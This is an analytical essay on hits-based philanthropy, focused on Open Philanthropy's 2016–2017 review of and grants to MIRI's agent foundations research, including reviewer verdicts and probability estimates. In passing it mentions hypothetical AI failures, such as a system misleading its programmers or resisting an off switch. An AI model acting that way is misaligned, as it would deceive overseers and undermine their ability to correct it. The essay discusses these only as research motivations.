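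Hits-based giving relies more on the funder's knowledge. Karnofsky wanted the funder to understand a cause deeply or to build a trusting relationship with someone who did. He warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding will tend to duplicate other funders' work or pick up projects they turned down for good reasons. For the same reason, he wanted to know what other funders in a field were doing and to hesitate over anything that seemed a natural fit for one of them. Neglect is thus an ambiguous sign, since a project may lack money because no funder has noticed it or because every funder who considered it turned it down.

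He also wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought a compromise among many people was likely to be defensible but unlikely to have extraordinary upside. Every grant needed the approval of Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, but the long-term aim was to let the best-informed person in each field largely determine the grants in that field. The funder would question that person closely at first and less as trust grew. Similarly, it would rather give a strong leader money with few or no conditions than pay an unremarkable organisation to carry out the funder's plan.

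In the essay's ideal grant, a trusted staff member who knows the field is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky, but when he asks about possible failures and gaps, the staff member has already thought about them. This questioning would catch a careless enthusiast, but not a thoughtful person who has considered every objection and still reached the wrong conclusion.

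Later that year, *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) described philanthropy, especially the hits-based kind, as driven by many judgement calls. People usually improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong. A programme officer who backs campaigns for housing reform sees bills pass or fail within a few years. One who backs a theory of ideal agents may never get comparable feedback, so the funder can't easily tell whether its growing trust in that officer is deserved.

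### Boldness and arrogance

Karnofsky expected critics to call hits-based giving arrogant, and he named three observable differences between arrogance and a hits-based mentality. A hits-based funder can be excited about an idea and still state its doubts, rather than being certain that its favourite cause is the best. It works hard to understand the case for and against an idea instead of jumping to conclusions. It also keeps to ordinary ethics. Karnofsky believed that people convinced of their own contrarian ideas had done a great deal of harm by deceiving and coercing others, and in the worst cases by using violence.

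All three safeguards concern the funder's conduct. If two funders were equally candid, well read and honest, but one supported a project that will succeed and the other a project that cannot, an observer could not use Karnofsky's comparison to tell which was which. An arrogant donor might also fund a hit by luck.

Honesty and respect for others limit the damage a mistaken project can do, and a funder that admits its doubts will find it easier to withdraw. Careful study helps it choose better projects when there is something to learn. But when the best-informed people disagree about whether a line of research could ever matter, as they did about MIRI's, a funder can read the research and interview experts thoroughly without settling the question, and its estimate of the chance of success may be no better founded than before.

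Karnofsky offered these differences to answer a criticism about character, and they answer it well. But they can't replace the rules he dropped, because most of those rules screened the projects themselves.

### Why lack of support is not a sign of promise

In the essay, Karnofsky observes that some of the best philanthropy is likely to look overconfident and poorly supported beforehand. This does not mean that a project which looks this way is more likely to be a hit. Because hits are rare, it is possible that almost no unsupported project becomes one, even if almost every hit looked unsupported beforehand. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. Karnofsky does not make this mistake himself, and he stresses that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, but his examples could easily lead readers to it.

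Suppose a funder could choose among 10,000 proposals, 10 of which would be hits, and 9 of those 10 look unsupported beforehand. What the funder can infer from a lack of support depends on how many of the other 9,990 also look unsupported.

| Share of the other proposals that look unsupported | Hits among unsupported proposals | Hits among supported proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 in 5,004 (0.18%) | 1 in 4,996 (0.02%) |
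| 80% | 9 in 8,001 (0.11%) | 1 in 1,999 (0.05%) |
| 95% | 9 in 9,500 (0.09%) | 1 in 500 (0.20%) |

If 95% of failures look unsupported, a supported proposal is about twice as likely to be a hit as an unsupported one, even though nine tenths of all hits are unsupported. If only half of failures look unsupported, a lack of support is a mildly good sign, but more than 99.8% of unsupported proposals still fail. Bad ideas usually lack evidence and expert backing too, so the lower rows are probably more realistic.

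Defenders of hits-based giving can reasonably reply that other funders will probably pay for the one supported hit anyway, while the nine unsupported ones may get nothing without an unusual donor. This is Karnofsky's argument from neglectedness, and it is a sound reason to search among unsupported projects, but not to think well of any particular one.

That reason has to come from the funder's own judgement. In the middle row, 9 of 8,001 unsupported proposals are hits. If a programme officer recommends 45% of the hits and 5% of the rest, the funder makes about 404 grants, of which 4 are hits, a rate of 1%. To reach the 10% in Karnofsky's example while still recommending 45% of the hits, the officer would have to recommend fewer than one in 200 of the rest. That is a lot to ask, since partners at the venture firm that Kerr and colleagues studied were poor at predicting which of their own investments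 would do best.

Karnofsky raised the problem of forgotten failures in a footnote. He thought the problem was limited, because even before their famous gifts, the donors in his examples would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. This makes it less likely that he picked a few lucky donors out of thousands, but the number of failures is still unknown.

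The same reasoning applies to criticism. If sceptics would reject 90% of future hits and 95% of future failures, a rejection is only about 1.06 times as probable for a failure as for a hit. The funder is therefore right to give disapproval alone little weight, and would be wrong to treat it as a good sign. Specific objections can still be informative, because critics are much more likely to find a false step in a proof, or show that a method has already failed elsewhere, when a project is bad than when it is good.

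### How the policy reads now

Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy no longer includes the list of seven dropped rules or the passages on friendship, bubbles and written justification. The funder still doesn't require strong evidence or consensus, relies on specialists it trusts, and considers importance, neglectedness, tractability and the best and worst cases.

Coefficient Giving has also added conditions. It now tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with strong records because it expects past performance to predict future results. Its investigators forecast a grant's chances and track the forecasts over time, which gives them feedback on their judgement. In 2016 the funder used a grant's worst case to decide how much care to take. It now gives the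 worst case a larger role, aiming for projects whose worst case is acceptable and whose partial success could already be highly valuable.

Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, that a funder can't always know beforehand whether a bet is productive or merely speculative. To judge this, she considers tractability, looking for a credible account of how the work would lead to change, people with the right expertise, and the possibility of incremental progress even when the final goal is distant. She pointed out that a problem may be neglected because progress on it is hard.

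By contrast, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, gives tractability less weight when choosing causes. He wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that Coefficient Giving had come to put more weight on importance and neglectedness, because opportunities open and close unexpectedly and some causes that had looked intractable made surprising progress. The two positions are compatible if a funder picks broad causes by their stakes and then asks Tuna's questions about each project. A funder that relaxed the tractability standard at both stages would have very few grounds for rejecting a project on an important and neglected problem.

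Berger has also changed his mind about feedback, though mainly for projects of moderate risk. He used to think the most cost-effective grants would be either safe ones, where the funder learns quickly, or very risky ones, whose enormous upside makes up for learning little. He wanted to avoid the middle, but now believes that policy advocacy and scientific research can compete with both extremes. He still accepts that a large enough upside can make up for not learning, especially in work on global catastrophes. Tuna regrets excessive caution. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data.

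Coefficient Giving still wants to fund odd projects. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger predicted that working with more donors would tempt the organisation to be more cautious, and said he wanted it to keep making some "weird-seeming bets". Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) quoted him in September as calling weirdness a cost, though one that philanthropy is well placed to bear. Berger recalled that the organisation first took up AI safety because a low probability of a very big outcome justified attention to it. That is an argument for entering a field, and it applies equally to every project in that field.

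Berger's example of an early AI bet that succeeded is easier to assess than agent foundations. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in the field. These figures let the funder see whether the programme could attract good applicants and whether anyone would hire them afterwards, though they don't show that AI has become safer.

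MIRI's research would have a harder time meeting the newer conditions. MIRI could offer theorems as legible outputs, but the funder still wouldn't know whether the theorems made AI any safer.

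## The 2016 review of MIRI's papers and the first grant

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016. It asked whether MIRI had made progress on the problems it had set itself, and whether solving those problems would do much to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It made the grant even though its answers to both questions were largely negative.

### How the review worked

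MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and the fifth, on logical induction, had not yet been written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what MIRI would gain from hiring one more researcher.

Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Three of the papers received two outside reviews each, and the fourth received only one because a suitable reviewer was so hard to find. No outsider reviewed logical induction.

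Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the division of labour in an email to MIRI. The outside reviewers were to judge the quality of the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Only the advisers were to judge whether more results of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. Soares (2016) reproduces the email and his reply as MIRI's executive director in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

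Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and spoke with its staff many times. Dewey, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

This was far more scrutiny than most small nonprofits receive, but as an experiment it had weaknesses. The reviewers did not assess papers from other AI safety researchers in the same way, so there was no comparison group. The four advisers were also comparing MIRI's agenda with one they had helped to write. As MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant, they had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research much closer to ordinary machine learning. Their judgement may still have been right, and few other people knew both subjects.

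MIRI and the funder also counted the results differently. Soares considered two of the papers halves of a single result. His own list of five included a paper that the reviewers never assessed, about how players in a game can form beliefs that allow for what the other players will actually do. He gave it a more than 40% chance of earning a good verdict from outsiders, higher than for any paper in the review.

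### What the reviewers wrote

Nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers, are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

The best-received paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that checks proofs about systems like itself. For example, a program might install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust every proof written in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar instead use a tower of assumptions, in which each additional round of replacement the program can survive requires a slightly stronger assumption. They implemented the idea in HOL, a logic that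 existing proof-checking software uses.

The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. They called the paper an important milestone and exceptionally well written. But nobody had yet used the method on an actual self-replacing program, and it was hard to predict how well it would work in practice, so the reviewer called the project "high-risk-high-reward".

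Two advisers' reviews of this paper are public. Both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, though one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both doubted that it would matter for safety, because they expected future AI systems to rely more on trained judgement and rules of thumb than on proofs. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual.

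"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. Its algorithm gives each statement a probability and revises it as the calculation continues. The revisions must be consistent with certain logical relations between statements, and in the end every provable statement gets probability 1 and every refutable one gets 0.

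One outside reviewer asked why these were the right properties to require and noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. If it grew as 2^(2^n), for example, the tenth step would take more than 10^300 operations. A decision-maker would have to stop much earlier, and the reviewer strongly suspected that there was no general way to tell how close the current probability was to the final one. The second outside reviewer was not very impressed either, but considered the paper's significance largely subjective. This reviewer wanted natural examples where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not.

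An adviser raised a similar problem from a safety perspective. The paper's guarantee is about what a system will eventually believe, so a system could satisfy it and still, when it has to act, be certain of something it hasn't proved. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

Soares accepted that the lack of natural examples was a weakness, but he was not looking for a practical algorithm. The existing ideal theories of learning from evidence cannot be computed at all, so he saw even a hopelessly slow algorithm as progress. That is a good answer only if later researchers can turn the ideal theory into something usable, which reviewers can't establish from the first step.

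The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning from results that arrive late. If each calculation takes longer than the last, a system has to predict many answers before it finds out whether its earlier predictions were right. The paper shows that, under strong assumptions, an algorithm can eventually predict as well as the best predictor available to it.

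The first outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. The reviewer also found it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about having too little. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Soares rejected the reviewer's suggestion of a simpler standard method, saying that it fails on an example in the paper.

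The first reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write them up correctly. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. These estimates for the same paper differ widely, even though difficulty should be one of the easier things for an outside specialist to judge. Both reviewers thought the paper was of little significance, and the adviser whose review is public thought it barely addressed the underlying problem.

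Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews of the draft, Vadim Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors", but described them as very mixed.

### The graduate student comparison

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion because some advisers thought a version of the programme could be very valuable if researchers pursued it effectively. The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall, except for the HOL paper.

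The funder also asked its advisers how much work the results represented in total. It summarised their view by comparing the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

This comparison attracted more attention than anything else in the review. A donor who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics called it unfair when explaining why he was giving to MIRI. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of these students, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also saw great value in framing a vague problem in technical terms, even if the theorems that follow are easy to prove. Students in an established field can make quick progress partly because someone else has already framed the problems.

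Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, replied that they had certainly not been counting papers. He and some of the others cared a great deal about building theories, and he pointed to the outside review of "Inductive Coherence", which covered whether the paper's definitions suited the problem. The donor then accepted that the reviewers had given substantial attention to theory-building. He still disagreed with Open Philanthropy about what to conclude when researchers can't clearly explain the value of their work. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected there might be less value to explain.

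The published reviews support Steinhardt. Their most serious criticisms concern motivation and definitions, and would have applied even if the theorems had been harder to prove. But the comparison is a poor summary of those criticisms. It measures the amount of work, with a threefold range, and covers only the reviewed results, not everything MIRI produced in those 18 months.

### MIRI's prediction that reviewers would not be impressed

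Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion with its staff than they had time for. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI added that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the negative reviews provided almost no evidence about its progress.

Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made substantial progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. A bad review is then only 1.125 times as probable without progress as with it, so someone who gave progress a 50% probability should lower it only to 47% after reading one. If reviewers were unimpressed by substantial progress only 30% of the time, a bad review would be three times as probable without progress as with it, and would lower the probability to 25%.

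Seven independent bad reviews, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would lower the probability from 50% to about 30%. But if every reviewer lacked the same background, as MIRI's prediction implied, seven reviews would provide little more evidence than one.

Praise would be more informative than criticism in this example. A good review would be twice as probable with progress (20%) as without it (10%), so it would raise the probability of progress from 50% to 67%. A grantee in this position has little to lose from a review and a fair amount to gain. But if the prediction were exactly right, and progress made no difference to the reviewers' reactions, praise would be uninformative too.

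Soares's own forecasts do not determine the ratio. Beckstead had asked him for the probability of each verdict, and Soares gave a single set of figures for each paper, rather than one set assuming progress and another assuming none.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews (good / middling / bad) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
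| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% / 57% / 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

Soares's forecasts were fairly accurate. If each paper received one verdict, independent of the others, these figures would imply a 50% chance of at least one good verdict. Soares also expected reviewers to complain that the paper on delays ignored obvious simplifications, and they did. He was less accurate in saying that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws, since one reviewer reported gaps in a main proof. But accurate forecasts show only that Soares understood his reviewers, because someone who had made no progress could have predicted their reactions just as well.

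There is a good case that the prediction was fair. Soares made it before seeing the reviews, because Beckstead had asked him what the results would mean. Beckstead thought the answer would help Open Philanthropy interpret them.

MIRI also had a reason for its view that did not depend on these papers. In comments that Open Philanthropy saw in part before the review, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly consists of greater conceptual clarity. He gave the example of a joke that it could be dangerous to hold the off switch of a powerful AI. It is progress to recognise that the joke contains a precise open problem, which is how to design a system that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. It is further progress to propose a solution and find out why it fails. None of this requires difficult mathematics. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas to be simple at their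 core, so reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have thought of those ideas themselves. Reviewers who judge results by their difficulty could easily miss this kind of progress.

Some of the reviewers shared these doubts about their own judgement. The outsider who criticised the motivation of "Inductive Coherence" had reacted the same way to a few other MIRI papers, but warned readers to be very sceptical of that reaction. The adviser who reviewed the paper thought they had very possibly misjudged it. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Perhaps understanding the research leads people to value it, although people who already find a subject promising are also more likely to spend years on it.

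However, the prediction gives less reason to discount Dewey's doubts. He spent about 100 hours on MIRI's work and talked with MIRI many times, and the funder was still unconvinced afterwards. Soares later took much of the blame, saying notes Dewey wrote midway through had revealed many misunderstandings. He may be right, but if 100 hours were too few, hardly any funder will ever be able to judge the work.

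The prediction also applies better to the quality of the papers than to their relevance, because an adviser could understand every theorem and still disagree with Soares about AI. Soares thought his main disagreements with the advisers were of this kind. He was more pessimistic about making advanced systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of system people build first.

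Yudkowsky had also written that when a MIRI solution looks hard, the researchers are "flailing around" in a subject that still confuses them. On that view, the difficulty of a result does not indicate how much progress it represents, so the reviewers' estimates of difficulty could hardly have counted against the programme. If his reasons for disregarding difficulty were good, the funder needed another test.

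Beckstead had invited Soares to propose a better way to judge whether MIRI had made progress. Soares proposed none in the parts of his reply that he published, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond talking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers, as it was already doing. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built a record of solving problems or failing to solve them. That hope was reasonable, but Open Philanthropy had to decide in 2016 without such a record.

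### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI for one year. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against the larger grant mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations.

MIRI could have survived without the grant. It had a budget of about $2 million a year and at least $2.4 million in reserve, and it expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016 from sources other than Open Philanthropy. The grant was about a quarter of its annual budget and was the largest it had ever received, though one individual donor had given more.

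Open Philanthropy gave many reasons for making a grant at all, and they fall into three groups.

The first is the chance that the reviewers were wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to assess the results. If the research had more potential than it seemed to, supporting it could be very valuable, especially as traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also thought the research might improve. In May 2016, MIRI had announced a second, machine-learning-based agenda that was too new to review.

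Other reasons for the grant did not depend on the theorems. Open Philanthropy expected it to increase the number of technical people working on AI risk without drawing many away from work where they would do more good. It also wanted some researchers to focus on how standard approaches could fail, and thought MIRI's unusual pessimism suited it to that work. MIRI had also given early support to two other Open Philanthropy grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, and had helped or inspired a number of researchers.

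The remaining reason for the grant was to pay MIRI for what it had already done. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for its early writing on the alignment problem. Its senior staff had also spent several times as long on the review as charities usually spent to receive a "participation grant" from GiveWell. Open Philanthropy said that this contribution alone would not justify the full amount.

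Only the first group is hits-based reasoning. Paying for past work involves no bet. Benefits such as a larger supply of researchers are uncertain, but a funder can expect them with reasonable confidence and check for them later. Open Philanthropy also thought there was a good chance that MIRI would do good in ways nobody could foresee, because this had happened before, so it didn't see these benefits as a long shot.

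The main text of Open Philanthropy's explanation never uses the term "hits-based", although Karnofsky had published his essay on the idea only a few months earlier. The argument that the reviewers might be wrong follows the essay's logic, but Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how likely they were to be wrong or what the research would be worth if they were, so nobody can tell whether this argument alone would have justified $500,000. The grant is an imperfect example of hits-based giving because much of the case for it didn't depend on the chance of a hit.

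The size of the grant is also hard to derive from hits-based reasoning. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure that it felt best signalled its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not deserve to have all its funding needs met. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers in the field, though it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be as valuable as theirs. A funder calculating expected value would instead have asked what each additional dollar would achieve.

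The decision makes sense in those terms if the benefits came mostly from what MIRI was already doing. The extra $1 million a year would have gone mainly to expansion, and hiring new researchers is worthwhile only if their research is valuable. A smaller grant could reward past work, keep MIRI involved in the field and preserve some chance of a hit without paying for several more people to follow an agenda the advisers doubted.

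Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it because others might associate them with MIRI. It thought MIRI could do more harm of this kind.

### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after one year, because it thought its main concerns would take longer to assess. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, when it would probably need at least one of "a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of the research", "impressive results" from the machine learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension" to renew.

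Stating these conditions in advance made it harder for Open Philanthropy to keep funding MIRI out of habit. The first condition also addressed the problem the review had exposed, by requiring MIRI to make its work easier to judge. But Open Philanthropy did not say how strong the new case would have to be or who would assess it, and MIRI could meet the broad third condition by training researchers or advising other organisations, without proving another theorem. If the funding stopped, an outsider could infer that MIRI had probably failed to meet any of the three conditions. But after a renewal, the outsider would need to know which condition MIRI had met before concluding anything about agent foundations.

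## How support grew from 2017 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would later explain its doubts about MIRI's research in more detail. Dewey, the programme officer who led its work on technical AI safety, did so in mid-2017. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he set out the case for HRAD, his doubts about it, and his estimate of the chance that it would matter. He wrote in a personal capacity. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff who read a draft disagreed with parts of it and sometimes with one another. Dewey thought it very likely that some of his claims were mistaken, though he couldn't tell which.

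### Dewey's assessment of HRAD

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of why the research mattered. He and others spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the argument, but these neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff, so he used a simpler one. In that version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough. If the designers lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake is likely to be catastrophic, so they need that description first.

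On this view, HRAD is a kind of basic science. Dewey observed that researchers who were simply dissatisfied with the lack of an explanation have often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. His examples, Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, are all remembered successes, as is the Green Revolution.

He accepted much of the argument, including the claim that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would produce a description anyone could apply to a real system, and tentatively put the chance at 25%. He found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix its behaviour. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he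 considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

Dewey said that trying to apply such descriptions to existing systems would be very informative, and that a success was the most likely thing to raise his estimate. But much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI won't resemble today's systems, and he didn't know how to get much evidence about whether HRAD would be useful in that case.

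Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers championed HRAD. MIRI's defenders could attribute this to MIRI being outside academia and writing in an unfamiliar style. Dewey accepted that explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which few philosophers had taken up. He was fairly sure the theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. But he had no comparable endorsement of HRAD from AI researchers. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, which suggests that they understood what they were rejecting. And researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as how to build a system that tolerates correction.

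Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if relatively little other alignment research took place.

Dewey favoured another approach then being researched, which drew heavily on Christiano's ideas and trained AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to emerge from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He put the probability that this and other alternatives were more promising than HRAD at roughly 75%. If they worked, HRAD would have little left to contribute, so he lowered his 20% estimate to about 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions. He also thought that if a lack of theory did cause problems, some would probably appear early, in weaker systems, and researchers could then turn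 to HRAD, though he accepted that some dangerous failures would appear only in very capable systems.

The 10% reflects considerable deference to MIRI, the grantee. Dewey wrote that the optimism of MIRI's researchers significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to assign, and that it would be wrong to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. This humility is reasonable, but people nearly always believe in the projects they work on, so their confidence alone is weak evidence. Dewey gave it more weight because he respected the researchers' earlier thinking about AI risk, though that is a different subject from whether axioms will help engineers.

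### Soares's reply

Soares thought Dewey's summary of the argument was decent but changed the step about minor mistakes. He worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He did not think an AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system didn't work, or that it was misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. If a safety-conscious team failed, he expected that it would either be unable to build advanced AI at all, or see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it in time.

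This claim is more modest than the one Dewey had reconstructed, and easier to believe. It also gives early failures a larger role, which partly supports Dewey's hope that researchers would get some warning. The remaining disagreement is about whether researchers could develop the missing theory after that warning. Soares thought that methods for directing a system's reasoning towards the right problems would be particularly hard to put together late in development.

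He replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He saw the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents for useful basic theory. He thought a good account of logical uncertainty could help the way Bayesian justifications now help machine learning. His examples show that abstract theory can become indispensable to engineers, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

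Dewey asked which foreseeable failures HRAD would prevent. A further comment in MIRI's defence listed several, such as a system that misleads its programmers, but added that open problems rarely correspond to specific failures. MIRI expected its research to help with many failures at once by improving people's general understanding. Basic research may well work this way, but this makes it harder to judge, because a funder can't evaluate HRAD by whether it solves a particular problem.

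Other commenters questioned Dewey's comparison. One suspected that Christiano's approach only looked more promising because it had received less criticism. Christiano agreed that it had received less scrutiny, but answered that it was also more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. A commenter also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. If they shared a blind spot, their opinions would count as fewer than four independent ones. For example, they would count as 1.6 if the errors of any two advisers had a correlation of 0.5. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning, so unfamiliarity can't explain his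 doubts.

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some HRAD work. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so the money would make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while many other technical safety projects needed a lot of staff time as well. But he expected most of the benefit of current grants to come from drawing capable people into the field, and HRAD was significantly worse at this than other safety research because it had so little support among AI researchers.

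He proposed funding enough HRAD to keep collecting evidence about its usefulness, let other researchers encounter it, and make it reasonably likely that people would find out if the work was more important than it seemed. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this, and he was ambivalent about funding it to do more. This is a better argument than appealing only to a 10% chance, because the grant is partly meant to buy information. The argument works only if the research produces information that the funder can interpret.

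### From a mature theory to a single grant

Dewey's 10% is the chance that HRAD would significantly help if it first reached a high level of maturity, not the chance that a grant to MIRI would succeed. To estimate the effect of a grant, a funder also needs the probability that the theory matures in time, the probability that the people building advanced AI use it, and the share of the result that depends on the grant. Dewey gave no figures for these, and the ones in the table are invented.

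| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mature theory would significantly help (Dewey) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The theory matures in time | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI developers use it | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Share that depends on this grant | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the grant makes the difference | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125 |

Dewey's 10% may already include some of the chance of adoption, since a theory nobody uses can't help much. Leaving out the adoption row would raise the middle estimate to 1 in 500. But the generous estimate is 320 times the cautious one, and none of that difference comes from the 10% that Dewey worked so hard to estimate.

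Even the cautious estimate can justify a large grant if human survival is at stake. At $3,600 a life, the cost of GiveWell's malaria grant, $3.75 million would save about 1,040 lives. A 1 in 40,000 chance of saving 8 billion people would save 200,000 lives in expectation. Significant help might not avert a catastrophe, but if it did so only 0.6% of the time, the grant would still save 1,200 lives in expectation, more than the same money would save from malaria.

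The same is true of almost any research on AI safety, however weak. Comparing HRAD with other safety research is more useful, because the 8 billion lives appear on both sides and cancel out. Dewey made this comparison and was significantly more enthusiastic about the other technical work Open Philanthropy supported.

### The October 2017 renewal

A few months after Dewey's essay, Open Philanthropy recommended a $3.75 million grant to MIRI over three years. This raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, and it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing the funding "sooner than expected".

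One reason support grew was a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research.

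The other reason for the larger grant was that it would stand out less. Open Philanthropy had chosen the size of the 2016 grant partly to avoid signalling too strong an endorsement of MIRI, and it had since made several more grants in AI safety. This reason would have applied even if its opinion of MIRI's research had not changed.

After weighing the technical advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

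This is a clear example of hits-based reasoning, since the funder expected the research to have little value but thought it might have a great deal. Open Philanthropy didn't say what probability it meant by "nontrivial", which could be 1% or 10%. Dewey's 10% was arguably nontrivial even before the review arrived. The funder also said that the case had become more robust, without saying that the probability had risen. Robustness matters mainly to a funder that adjusts rough estimates towards a prior, as Karnofsky had recommended in 2011.

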